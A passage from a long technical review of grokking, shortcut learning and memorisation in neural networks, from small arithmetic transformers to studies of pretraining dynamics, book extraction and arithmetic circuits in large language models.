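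All these features fit the training data about equally well, so Pope's count doesn't favour any of them. But in another experiment, the researchers made the simple feature uninformative for 10% of the examples, so a network that used only that feature could reach at most 95% accuracy. The 49 complex features, now with seven bands each, still predicted every answer. Six networks of different sizes nevertheless relied on the simple feature alone. They reached 94% to 95% on test data but 98.4% to 99.9% on training data, so they had apparently memorised most of the exceptions. This happened even with the best settings from a search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay.

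This is a counterexample to the simple version of Pope's hypothesis, since the network learned a circuit that worked for 95% of the training examples and memorised the rest, instead of learning one that worked for all of them. Coherent gradients may explain why. In a simpler case, a feature has three bands, with one class at 0 and the other at −1 or 1 equally often. If a model multiplies this feature by a weight, raising the weight helps on the examples at 1 and hurts just as much on those at −1, so the gradients cancel. The network has to build something like the feature's absolute value before the examples can reinforce a shared circuit. The gradients for the simple feature, however, add up from the first step, and by the time the network has used it to fit most of the examples, little gradient remains for learning anything else.

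The datasets were artificial, and their designers made some features much harder to learn than others. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations of extreme simplicity bias used partly synthetic data because features are hard to define in natural data. They set out to define features rigorously for networks with one hidden layer.

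Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish blond from dark hair in 162,000 pictures of celebrities, of which only 0.85% showed blond men. The model was 94.6% accurate overall but only 40.4% accurate on blond men, its worst group. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that a preference for simplicity can do harm even when the groups are the same size and there is no obvious shortcut, if one group's examples are more complex for the model.

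Sometimes the shortcut is also the more general circuit. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on a version of MNIST with red and green digits. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so the digit's shape matched the label for only 75% of the training images. Colour matched it for 80% in one part of the training set and 90% in the other, but for only 10% of the test images. With ordinary training, the network reached 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. Colour scores higher than shape on Pope's count, so his hypothesis predicts this failure.

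Replacing weight decay with a penalty on large logits raised the test accuracy to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. The network still learned the colour cue, but made less confident predictions from it, so the shape could override them. A variant of the penalty raised accuracy on the worst group of photographs to 83.2%. But the researchers chose the settings for the coloured digits with access to the test environment, which isn't normally available. The result shows that one training set contained enough information to learn the shapes, but not that the penalty would reliably make a network learn them in practice.

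Starvation can also be useful. If new data share the dominant feature, neglecting the weaker ones may keep the network from fitting accidental patterns.

### The low-hanging fruit prior

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a post based on research from summer 2023, argues that once gradient descent has found something that lowers the loss, refining it or adding to it is easier than replacing it with a simpler overall solution. The post therefore predicts that networks will tend to combine many shallow circuits and rules of thumb that work in parallel.

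Suppose a task has a solution made of two circuits with ten parameters each, and each parameter has two possible values. If each circuit lowers the loss by itself, a random search can find them one after the other in about 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 tries. Finding a simpler algorithm with 15 parameters would take about 32,768 tries if it didn't lower the loss until all 15 were right. Gradient descent doesn't search at random, so these numbers only illustrate the advantage of solutions whose parts each lower the loss on their own.

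In one of the post's two experiments, each image combined a handwritten digit with a pattern that had the same label, so either was enough to classify it. The network learned both at similar rates. The post predicts that a network will learn both solutions only when they are similarly complex, which could explain why other classifiers ignored the cars and trucks. A calculation in the post also suggests when a second circuit still gets a useful gradient. If each circuit is certain about 90% of the images and guesses on the rest, and their failures are independent, one circuit leaves 10% to chance and both together leave 1%, so adding the second cuts the loss tenfold. The red arrows cover every position, so they leave no uncertain cases for a second circuit to resolve.

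The other experiment used modular addition, where the circuits for different frequencies formed in sequence, as the argument predicts. But pairs or triples of circuits often appeared at or near the same time, which would be unlikely if training found them independently, one at a time. The post includes no statistical analysis of this clustering. Each frequency also helps with every pair of inputs in the table, so the experiment supports the claim that training builds an algorithm in stages more than the claim that it settles for shallow circuits.

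### A rule alongside its exceptions

Power and colleagues found that a network can learn a rule even when some of its training equations have wrong answers. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, looked inside such networks. They used squared-error loss to train a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on half the table for addition modulo 97. They replaced 35% of the training answers, about 1,650 of 4,704, with random ones.

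| Weight decay | Accuracy on training pairs (including wrong answers) | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| 5 | Between 70% and 90% | Near 100% |
| 15 | About 65% | Near 100% |
| 20 | Chance | Chance |

Without weight decay, the network both learned the rule and memorised the mislabelled pairs. With a weight decay of 15, it gave the true answers to those pairs, although training counted these answers as errors. At 20, it learned the rule, then lost it as its weights shrank towards zero.

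The rule and the exceptions relied on different neurons. Doshi and colleagues scored each neuron by how far its weights concentrated on a single frequency, as the rotation algorithm requires. Without weight decay, the neurons split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. Removing the lowest-scoring neurons first erased the wrong answers but left accuracy on new pairs high. Removing the highest-scoring neurons first reduced accuracy on new pairs but left the wrong answers in place.

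Weight decay and dropout both left fewer memorising neurons and more periodic ones. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output, kept the memorising neurons but reduced their contribution. In the regularised runs, the network first became accurate on both training and new pairs. Then its training accuracy suddenly fell to about 65% as it unlearned the wrong answers. This supports Pope's claim that weight decay can remove shallow circuits while they still help fit the training examples.

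Networks trained on more of the table tolerated more corruption. With very little data or very noisy labels, they only memorised. With plenty of data, they corrected some of the wrong answers even without regularisation. The results were less robust with cross-entropy loss, where networks needed more regularisation and corrected wrong answers only within a narrow range of weight decay.

### How much depends on chance

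Most grokking studies report a few runs, but whether a network groks at all can depend on luck. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with 11,856 parameters many times on small arithmetic tasks, and counted a run as grokked if it reached 70% accuracy on held-out inputs. For addition modulo 10, with 80 of the 100 pairs in the training set, the share of runs that grokked rose and then collapsed as weight decay increased:

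| Weight decay | Runs that grokked |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 1.0 | 0% |

The 70% threshold is rather low for this task, because a network that memorised the 80 pairs and learned only that a + b equals b + a would get about 73% of the held-out pairs right on average. Raising the threshold to 80% lowers the best rate from 90% to 70%, but the overall pattern remains.

The amount of data had a similarly large effect. On (a × b + c × d) modulo 10, which has 10,000 possible inputs, 4 of 10 runs grokked with 2,000 training examples and all 10 did with 3,000. None did with about 800, which could easily be mistaken for a limit of such a small network. The number of possible answers also mattered. With 2,000 examples, changing the modulus from 10 to 8 raised the number of runs that grokked from 4 to 10, while changing the formula to (a + b) × (c + d) lowered it only to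 3.

Even rounding could decide whether a single run grokked. Computers round the results of sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Ootani trained 300 pairs of networks that differed only in this order, because one network in each pair used a single processor thread and the other used four. In 49 pairs, one network grokked and the other didn't, though the number that grokked was similar in the two groups, at 74 and 81. Switching from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor changed the outcome in 19 of 100 pairs, with 86 networks grokking in one group and 85 in the other.

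Larger networks may be less sensitive than these tiny ones, but the result is still a good reason to put little weight on single runs, such as the informal learning-rate tests that followed Pope's post.

Ootani also measured how periodic each network's output was, defined as how strongly the correct answer's logit concentrated on one frequency across the whole table. Across 42 networks for each modulus, this measure correlated with held-out accuracy at 0.37 for modulus 7 and 0.65 for modulus 10. The correlation is little evidence about the mechanism, because modular addition is periodic, so a network that answers correctly produces a periodic pattern almost by definition. The groups were also uneven, with only 3 failures for modulus 7 and only 5 successes for modulus 10. The embeddings did not form the clean circles that Nanda and colleagues found in their larger network.

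### General strategies that fade

In-context learning is the ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the network's parameters. *The transient nature of emergent in-context learning in transformers* (Singh et al., 2023) describes experiments in which this ability appears during training and is then replaced by stored answers.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the competing circuits in a two-layer transformer. Each training sequence came from one of K Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The network had to predict the next state from ten possibilities. A general method is to count how often each state has followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain. The memorising method is to recognise which of the K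 chains produced the sequence and recall that chain's stored probabilities. This needs a shorter sequence to predict well, but fails on new chains.

| Number of training chains | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | The network memorises the chains and never learns the general method |
| From about 94 to about 7,000 | It learns the general method, then replaces it with memorised chains |
| Above about 7,000 | It keeps the general method |

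The lower threshold depends on which circuit develops faster. The general circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorisation takes longer when there are more. In a simple model of the competition, the network's prediction is a weighted average of the two circuits' predictions, and each circuit's gradient is multiplied by its weight. A circuit with a weight of 0.1 gets a tenth of the gradient it would get alone, so an early lead can decide the outcome even if the other circuit would eventually have been better. Near the threshold, each of 64 runs with different starting parameters either developed the general circuit early or had not developed it after 50,000 steps.

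Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the learning speeds. The threshold roughly doubled when they slowed the general circuit's learning, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was seeing. This is good causal evidence, because slowing the general circuit's updates changed neither the data nor what the network could represent.

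Above the lower threshold, the general circuit forms first, but memorisation can still replace it because memorised probabilities eventually give a lower training loss than counts from a limited sequence. In the efficiency theory, by contrast, both circuits fit the training data equally well, and the parameter norm determines which one remains. Pope's count also leaves out how much a circuit helps on each sequence. A stored chain helps only with its own sequences, but it helps more on each of them than the counting method, which helps with every sequence.

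The upper threshold seems to depend on how many chains the network can store and retrieve. Its value is less certain, because Gibson and colleagues estimated it by extrapolating from how long the general phase lasted. Another extrapolation, from the share of chains the network memorised, gives about 5,000.

### Where the preference fails

In the red arrow and coloured digit examples, the training data rewarded the wrong general circuit, so they don't show that the preference for general circuits has failed. Training longer on the same data is unlikely to fix this. Adding examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer should help, though a few may not be enough, since a network can memorise them as exceptions.

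The preference itself fails when a network keeps circuits that serve fewer training examples than an available alternative. This can happen under several conditions:

- **The general circuit is hard to build.** Its gradients cancel until the network has the right features, and by then something easier has fitted most of the data. This may be why the transformer of Power and colleagues memorised its polynomial.
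- **There is too little data.** Below the critical dataset size, weight decay favours memorisation.
- **The rule contradicts some of the training answers.** The network then has a reason to store exceptions, and may keep them unless regularisation makes them too costly.
- **Memorised answers fit the training data better than the rule does.** If the network has room to store them, they can displace a general circuit that has already formed.

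## Do large language models grok during pretraining?

Researchers have not found classic grokking in the pretraining of a large language model, but they have found milder delays, in which a model improves at a task after its loss on related text has levelled off. They have also found that large models can reproduce whole books, so general circuits evidently do not replace everything a model has memorised.

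### What is different about pretraining

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, over trillions of tokens. It typically goes through this text about once, whereas the division network of Power and colleagues trained on the same 4,656 equations for up to a million steps. The model can't have memorised a passage it hasn't seen before, so its training loss on a new passage also measures generalisation. The gap between training and test accuracy that defines grokking can therefore only be small, except on text that occurs many times.

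The loss also never reaches zero, because many different words can follow "She opened the". The gradient therefore doesn't fade as it did in arithmetic. New text keeps producing errors, and storing one passage does nothing to reduce the error on the next. General circuits should therefore get steady reinforcement from the start, which is a reason to expect less delay than in arithmetic. (Progress can stall for other reasons. *Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation* describes how the part of the gradient that raises the correct token's logit can come to oppose the part that lowers the others, so that improving one worsens the other.)

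A language model learns thousands of skills at different times, and a late improvement in one would barely show in the average loss. Grokking could still occur within a single skill if the model first learned to handle particular examples and only later learned the rule behind them.

### Late gains in a 7-billion-parameter model

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) looks for such delays in OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It uses ten checkpoints, copies of the model saved at regular intervals during pretraining. For each of four domains (maths, code, common-sense questions and organic chemistry), it takes 10,000 samples of the pretraining text and a benchmark of test questions.

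They counted a text sample as memorised from the checkpoint after which its loss stayed below a threshold and within 0.05 of its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned every checkpoint to follow instructions, then recorded the checkpoint from which the model consistently answered each question correctly. They grouped the text and the questions by these times, and paired each group of text with the questions closest to it in meaning.

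The loss settled at different times for different text, so there was no single moment of grokking. But in four pairs of maths text and question groups, accuracy on the questions rose only after the loss on the matching text had settled. The delay was longer for text whose loss settled later.

"Memorised" means much less here than in arithmetic. Li and colleagues tried loss thresholds between 1.5 and 2.0 to test how much the choice mattered. At a loss of 2.0, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 14% on average, so its chance of reproducing 50 tokens in a row is less than 1 in 10⁴³. A model could reach that loss by being good at predicting chemistry writing in general. Li and colleagues note that the loss on some text may settle before the model has trained on it, which most people would call generalisation.

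The way they grouped the questions also makes the improvement look sudden. Each group contains questions that the model began to answer reliably at the same checkpoint, so the group's accuracy has to jump there. And they focused on text that settled early, which left more time for accuracy to rise afterwards.

Their measurements inside the model are more relevant to Pope's hypothesis. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. For every text sample, Li and colleagues listed the experts that contributed most in each layer. They then counted the number of changes needed to turn one sample's list into another's. For example, turning the list 3, 1, 5 into 3, 5 takes one change.

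Early in pretraining, nearly all samples took the same route through the experts. The routes then diverged. After the loss on a group of samples had settled, the routes within that group became more alike again. Routes for maths and code did not converge on each other, so the change wasn't just a drift towards a few popular experts. Routes converged most in the early layers and became more varied in the last layer.

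This is roughly what we would expect if shared circuits were replacing separate ones. The evidence is indirect, though, because two samples can use the same experts without those experts computing anything general.

Li and colleagues also report that the similarity of routes, and how smoothly each route runs from layer to layer, correlate with benchmark accuracy, with absolute correlations of at least 0.92. But they included only checkpoints after accuracy had begun to rise steadily, and their rank correlations are the values that four to six checkpoints would produce. With so few points, almost any two quantities that change steadily will correlate strongly.

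### Phrases the model has and hasn't seen

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues criticised this design in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (June 2026) because it has no held-out data and because the fine-tuning makes it unclear what pretraining alone contributed. They built something closer to a test set, using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

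The researchers trained small language models from scratch and searched the training text for the phrase that decides each pair, here "this sketch" or "this sketches". If either version appeared word for word, they counted the pair as exposed. The table shows how many training steps passed between reaching 80% accuracy on exposed pairs and reaching 80% on unexposed pairs, for three runs of a 60-million-parameter model.

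| Grammatical pattern | Example | Delay in steps | Runs with a significant delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, set 1 | this sketch | 100–500 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner and noun, set 2 | | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 1 | Paula references | 300–500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 2 | students perform | 300–900 | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular verb forms | the mushroom went | 500–600 | 3 of 3 |
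| Sentences with "there is" | there is soon to | 400–500 | 3 of 3 |

A delay counted as significant if fewer than 5% of random divisions of the same pairs produced a delay as long. Models with 35 million and 130 million parameters generally learned in the same order. During the delay, the model also got much better at predicting the unexposed phrases, and a few attention heads began to link the critical word to the word that determines its form.

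These results suggest that a language model can get familiar phrases right somewhat before it applies the rule to unfamiliar ones. However, the delay is only a few hundred steps out of 2,000, and it may have a simpler cause. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, which a model learns sooner, and dividing the pairs at random doesn't control for that. A pair also counted as exposed even if its phrase first occurred late in training, after the model had learned to get it right. Muckatira and colleagues selected the six patterns from a benchmark of 67, keeping only those where they could measure a transition.

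### Models that go back and forth

Both of these studies look for a one-way change from memorising to generalising. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, a May 2026 blog post by Wen, Wu and colleagues, reports changes in both directions. It tests checkpoints of OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion) on questions where a superficial pattern and the actual task lead to different answers. One prompt shows three subtraction and addition problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, then asks for 68 − 60. The model answers 4 if it continues the pattern and 8 if it does the subtraction.

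The larger OLMo 3 model answered 81% of such questions correctly after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks changed smoothly throughout. One more training step on a random document hardly changed the model's answers, so the swings were not caused by a single unlucky update. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

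By contrast, Varma and colleagues' networks kept the rule as long as they continued training on the same data. OLMo 3 is unlikely to have forgotten how to subtract and relearned it within 40 billion tokens. More likely, the model had circuits for both behaviours all along, and small changes determined which one produced the answer.

Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data determine which ones win. Their evidence is that, by continuing training from one checkpoint on selected text, they could hold the model to either behaviour on the question above. This shows that data affect the balance between the two, but not that the model was short of capacity.

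### Shared gradients in language models

Mircea and colleagues apply the reinforcement argument to language models. They propose that gradients shared between examples lead to shared solutions, and that such solutions are "inherently generalizing". They tested this on one case of learning a shared solution, the emergence of circuits during training, and report that their hypothesis can explain it. The hypothesis is much the same idea as Chatterjee's coherent gradients.

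The emergence of circuits also fits the efficiency theory, so an intervention would be the most informative test. For example, researchers could reverse Chatterjee's clipping experiment by removing the part of the gradient that many examples share, then check whether a general circuit still forms.

"Inherently generalizing" is also too strong if it is meant to cover every kind of new data. The positions in the chess book with red arrows share a gradient too, but it leads to a shortcut. Wen and colleagues found no simple link between gradients and generalisation. They tried to predict each checkpoint's performance on their questions from the similarity of its gradients across test examples, and from several measures of the complexity of its activity and gradients. Many of these measures had average correlations of 0.45 to 0.54 with performance, but random numbers gave 0.4 once the best layer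 was picked. They measured gradients on test questions at finished checkpoints, so their result does not rule out a role for shared gradients while a circuit is forming.

### How much can a model store?

A model with limited room can't memorise everything, which could by itself push it towards general circuits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much room there is. Their measure is based on compression:

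bits memorised = bits needed to write down the data − bits needed with the model's help

They trained models on random sequences, which contain no rule to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits to write down. Using a model's predictions can reduce this number, from 704 if the model has stored nothing about the sequence to zero if it predicts every token correctly with certainty.

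As the researchers added sequences, the total number of bits memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 35,600 complete sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store the data.

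Real text contains rules, so Morris and colleagues measured what a model had memorised about its particular training set by subtracting whatever a reference model trained on much more text could already predict. Models trained on small sets mostly memorised them. Predictions on new text got worse as the sets approached the model's capacity, then rapidly improved once the sets exceeded it. One theory they mention is that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to share information between passages.

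Morris and colleagues call this improvement grokking, but they compared separate models trained on different amounts of text, not one model at different times.

Their threshold is also different from the critical dataset size, where memorising stops being the more efficient option. Running out of capacity can force a network to generalise, but a network can reach the critical size with most of its capacity unused. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues decoded has roughly 227,000 parameters. At Song and Ye's estimate for similar small networks, 0.785 bits per parameter, it could store about 178,000 bits. The networks that Varma and colleagues trained from scratch began to generalise partly at around 2,000 pairs, whose answers take about 13,600 bits to store, a small fraction of that capacity.

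Capacity matters more for large language models because they train on so much text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. They measured capacity on models of up to 20 million parameters, so applying their estimate to this one is a big extrapolation. If the estimate holds, the model can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token, which is too little to retain most of what it trains on. They also predict that, for most modern models, nobody could tell from the loss on an average passage whether it was in the training data.

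### Whole books in a model's parameters

Averages can hide a lot of memorised text. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the whole book, and counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. This is a strict threshold for 50 tokens in a row, because it requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

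Most models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters from Meta, was the main exception:

| Book | Share that could be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3% |
| *The Alchemist* | 49.1% |
| *Beloved* | About 12.5% |
| *Sandman Slim* | Less than 0.4% |

The model could produce a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book from only its first few words. With prompts of 800 tokens instead of 50, the share of *Beloved* extracted rose to nearly 80%. On books published after the model's training data ended, the method found only copyright notices and popular quotations, so it was not counting fluent writing as memorised text.

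Exact matching can also miss memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage from *The Great Gatsby* or a similar test book that a model had zero probability of continuing exactly, but an 86% probability of continuing with at most five small edits.

Storing a book takes very little of a large model's capacity. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, or about 68,000 tokens at four characters each. Suppose that a model with a general knowledge of English has to memorise only 3 more bits per token (an invented figure). The novel then takes about 200,000 bits, less than a millionth of what a model with 70 billion parameters could hold at 3.6 bits per parameter. A model can therefore retain many books and use nearly all of its parameters for other things.

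Repetition probably explains much of why models memorise some books more than others. Cooper and colleagues found that the seven largest models they tested, which came from several companies, had all memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*. Both contain famous quotations that occur many times on the internet. Other factors matter too, because newer Llama models typically memorised more than older ones of similar size, even though all of them trained on the same collection of books.

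### Why rare cases need storing

Some memorisation helps a model perform well on new data. Feldman (2020) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that when many kinds of example are rare, a learner has to memorise individual examples to be as accurate as possible.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model learns to form plurals from 10,000 uses of nouns. Adding "s" is right for 95% of uses. The other 5% are spread evenly over 500 irregular nouns such as "ox", so each accounts for one use in 10,000. About 63% of these nouns will occur at least once in the training data. A model that learns only the rule gets 95% of new uses right, while a model that also stores each exception it has seen gets about 98%. A model that stored "oxen" only after a second example might never store it, because the training data may not contain a second one.

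A circuit that stores "oxen" is shallow in Pope's sense, but it is right whenever the word comes up again. Removing every shallow circuit would therefore make the model worse on new text. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that fits this: among similar languages, models tend to memorise more text in those with less training data. But Feldman's argument doesn't explain why a model would store a whole novel, most of which doesn't help predict other text.

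### Competition or coexistence?

On balance, memorising and generalising mostly coexist in large models, and larger models tend to do more of both. Researchers could extract 1.2% of *The Great Gatsby* word for word from Llama 2 7B and 20.9% from Llama 2 70B. On several of the tests by Wen and colleagues, small models relied on superficial patterns, while large ones often did the actual task. We would not expect the largest models to be ahead on both if memorised text generally displaced general circuits.

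Some competition between circuits probably remains in models of the same size, as it does in the small models that Morris and colleagues filled to capacity. Two circuits can also compete to determine a particular answer while both remain in the model, which would explain the swings in OLMo 3. Neither kind of competition has to end with the general circuit replacing the memorised one. The small networks that learned modular addition along with hundreds of wrong answers kept both circuits.

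The memorised books are only weak evidence against Pope's hypothesis. He expected stored answers to decay because training reinforces them so rarely, but a famous passage may occur thousands of times in the training text, and on his account each occurrence would reinforce the circuit that reproduces it. A model that retained large amounts of text after training on it only once would be stronger evidence against him. Extraction studies can't yet show whether real models do this, because researchers rarely know how many copies of a passage the training data contained.

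## Do large models calculate and reason with general circuits?

Large language models seem to do arithmetic with circuits that are much more general than stored answers but often less general than a complete algorithm. Researchers had to trace the calculation inside the models to learn this, because correct answers alone can't show which kind of circuit produced them.

### Why a high score doesn't settle it

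*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, gets 98% of sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 right. The model could be applying a rule or recalling stored answers. There are only 10,000 such sums, and each answer lies between 0 and 198, so it takes about 7.6 bits to store. The full table would take about 76,000 bits, a tiny fraction of the roughly 29 billion that a model of this size might hold. Most of these sums probably also occur in the model's training text, so they are a poor test of generalisation.

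A model that reliably adds numbers of up to ten digits must use something more general than a lookup table, because there are 10²⁰ pairs of such numbers, far too many to store. But it could still be combining many partial rules.

### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the mechanism behind arithmetic in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", in which each number is a single token, and kept only those the model answered correctly.

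Their main method was activation patching. The researchers ran a model on "226 − 68 =" but replaced the activation (output) of one part of the network with the one it produced on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If this made the answer 158 less likely, that part mattered. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the layers of neurons in the second half of the network work out the answer. When the researchers replaced every activation outside this circuit with its average, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer.

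About 200 neurons per layer were needed, or roughly 1.5%. Many respond to a recognisable pattern. One responds to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or lies in a certain range. The researchers call these rules heuristics, and they matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic.

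Each rule is too vague to give an answer, but a few together can do it. As a simplified example, suppose three neurons each add 1 to the logit of every answer that fits their rule. (Only the first rule comes from the study.)

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 140 and 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **158** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
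| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The researchers tested this account by deleting neurons. When they deleted all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on the prompts the heuristic applied to, and generally fell less on other prompts. Accuracy fell further when they deleted neurons from several of the heuristics that applied to a prompt. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

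This is good evidence that these neurons produce the answers, but weaker evidence that no algorithm underlies them, because the researchers chose the categories by looking for patterns people can recognise, a limitation they acknowledge. The fit could also be fairly loose, since a neuron counted as a match if its strongest prompts overlapped with a category by more than 60%.

### Addition on a helix

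Kantamneni and Tegmark studied addition in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that all three use a version of the rotation algorithm that small transformers learn for modular addition. Ordinary addition has no modulus, but the last digit of a number repeats every 10 and the last two digits every 100. In these models, each number has a position on four circles, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, as well as a position along a line. A circle and a line together make a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase:

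helix(a) = C × [a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

C is a table of fitted weights that turns these nine values into the thousands of values in an activation. For 36 + 59, adding the angles gives 5 on the circle of 10 and 95 on the circle of 100. The numbers 95 and 195 fall at the same point on every circle, so only their positions on the line differ.

To check that GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers changed the first number in a prompt, then patched in the activation for the original number and measured how much the original answer's logit rose. The real activation raised it by 8.34 and the fitted helix by 7.21, or 86% as much. A polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. The helix had 95% of the real activation's effect when the task was subtracting 23, but only 66% when it was multiplying by 1.5. That was less than the effect of a standard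 nine-part summary of the activations that assumed no particular shape, so GPT-J's representation of numbers probably includes something besides the helix.

In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 combine the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer. When the researchers replaced the most important 1% of neurons with simple linear and periodic formulas, and fixed the rest at their averages, the model performed about 75% as well as it did with those neurons' real activations. They could not isolate the step that multiplies the sines and cosines, so this central part of the algorithm is still a guess. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be one of several methods used together.

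### Do these findings conflict?

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both found that attention heads move the numbers to the last position, where a small share of the neurons does most of the calculation. Many of the heuristics are also waves. For example, cos(2πa/2) is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so a neuron that uses the circle with period 2 also detects even numbers. A neuron that uses the circle with period 10 can detect a last digit, and one that uses the line can detect a range.

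The two papers disagree mainly about how the neurons are organised. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model forms a single representation of the sum, which later neurons use. Nikankin and colleagues think many independent rules each contribute a little to the answer. But a neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180 needs some information about the answer. It could get a rough value in one step by subtracting one position on the line from the other. Detecting that the answer ends in 8 requires more information, which a helix representing the answer would supply.

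The percentages can't settle the question because they measure different things. The 96% is how well the model performs with only the circuit's parts working normally, whatever those parts compute. The 91% is a share of neurons, and the 75% is how well simplified neurons perform compared with real ones. The more recent *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) describes models as comparing measurements using a weighted mix of simple cues, but states that its methods don't uniquely identify the mechanism.

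Both arithmetic studies also used models that read a whole number as one token. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Gemma 2 9B reads one digit at a time, so it must need extra steps to combine the digits.

### Lookup tables that a model reuses

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, seems to combine narrow rules in a fairly general procedure. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced its calculations in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using a method from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. They replaced the model's neurons with a trained substitute of 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and mapped which features influenced an answer. They checked the map by strengthening or suppressing those features in the original model.

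For 36 + 59, the model follows two paths at once. One adds "something near 36" to "something near 60" and gets an answer near 92. The other looks up the last digit of the sum, which is 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in school. A model's own explanation is therefore no better evidence of the mechanism than its score is.

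The feature for 6 + 9 is an entry in a memorised table, but the model uses it in many other contexts. It is active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It also helps predict years in academic references. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, and its volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The reference contains no written sum, so the model can't have predicted the year just by recognising a familiar addition problem.

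Some circuits also serve several languages. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used many of the same features for "opposite" and "small", and separate ones for the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in all three languages, although they had to use six times the normal strength. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, which suggests that larger models may have more general circuits.

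These are selected successes. The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it revealed only a small part of the mechanism, so we can't tell from this work how much of the model's behaviour such circuits explain.

Several papers from 2026 look for the same kind of reuse:

- *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) reports it for counting down.
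- In *Assign and Add* (2026), a transformer trained on arithmetic used one modular-addition circuit for both numbers and variables.
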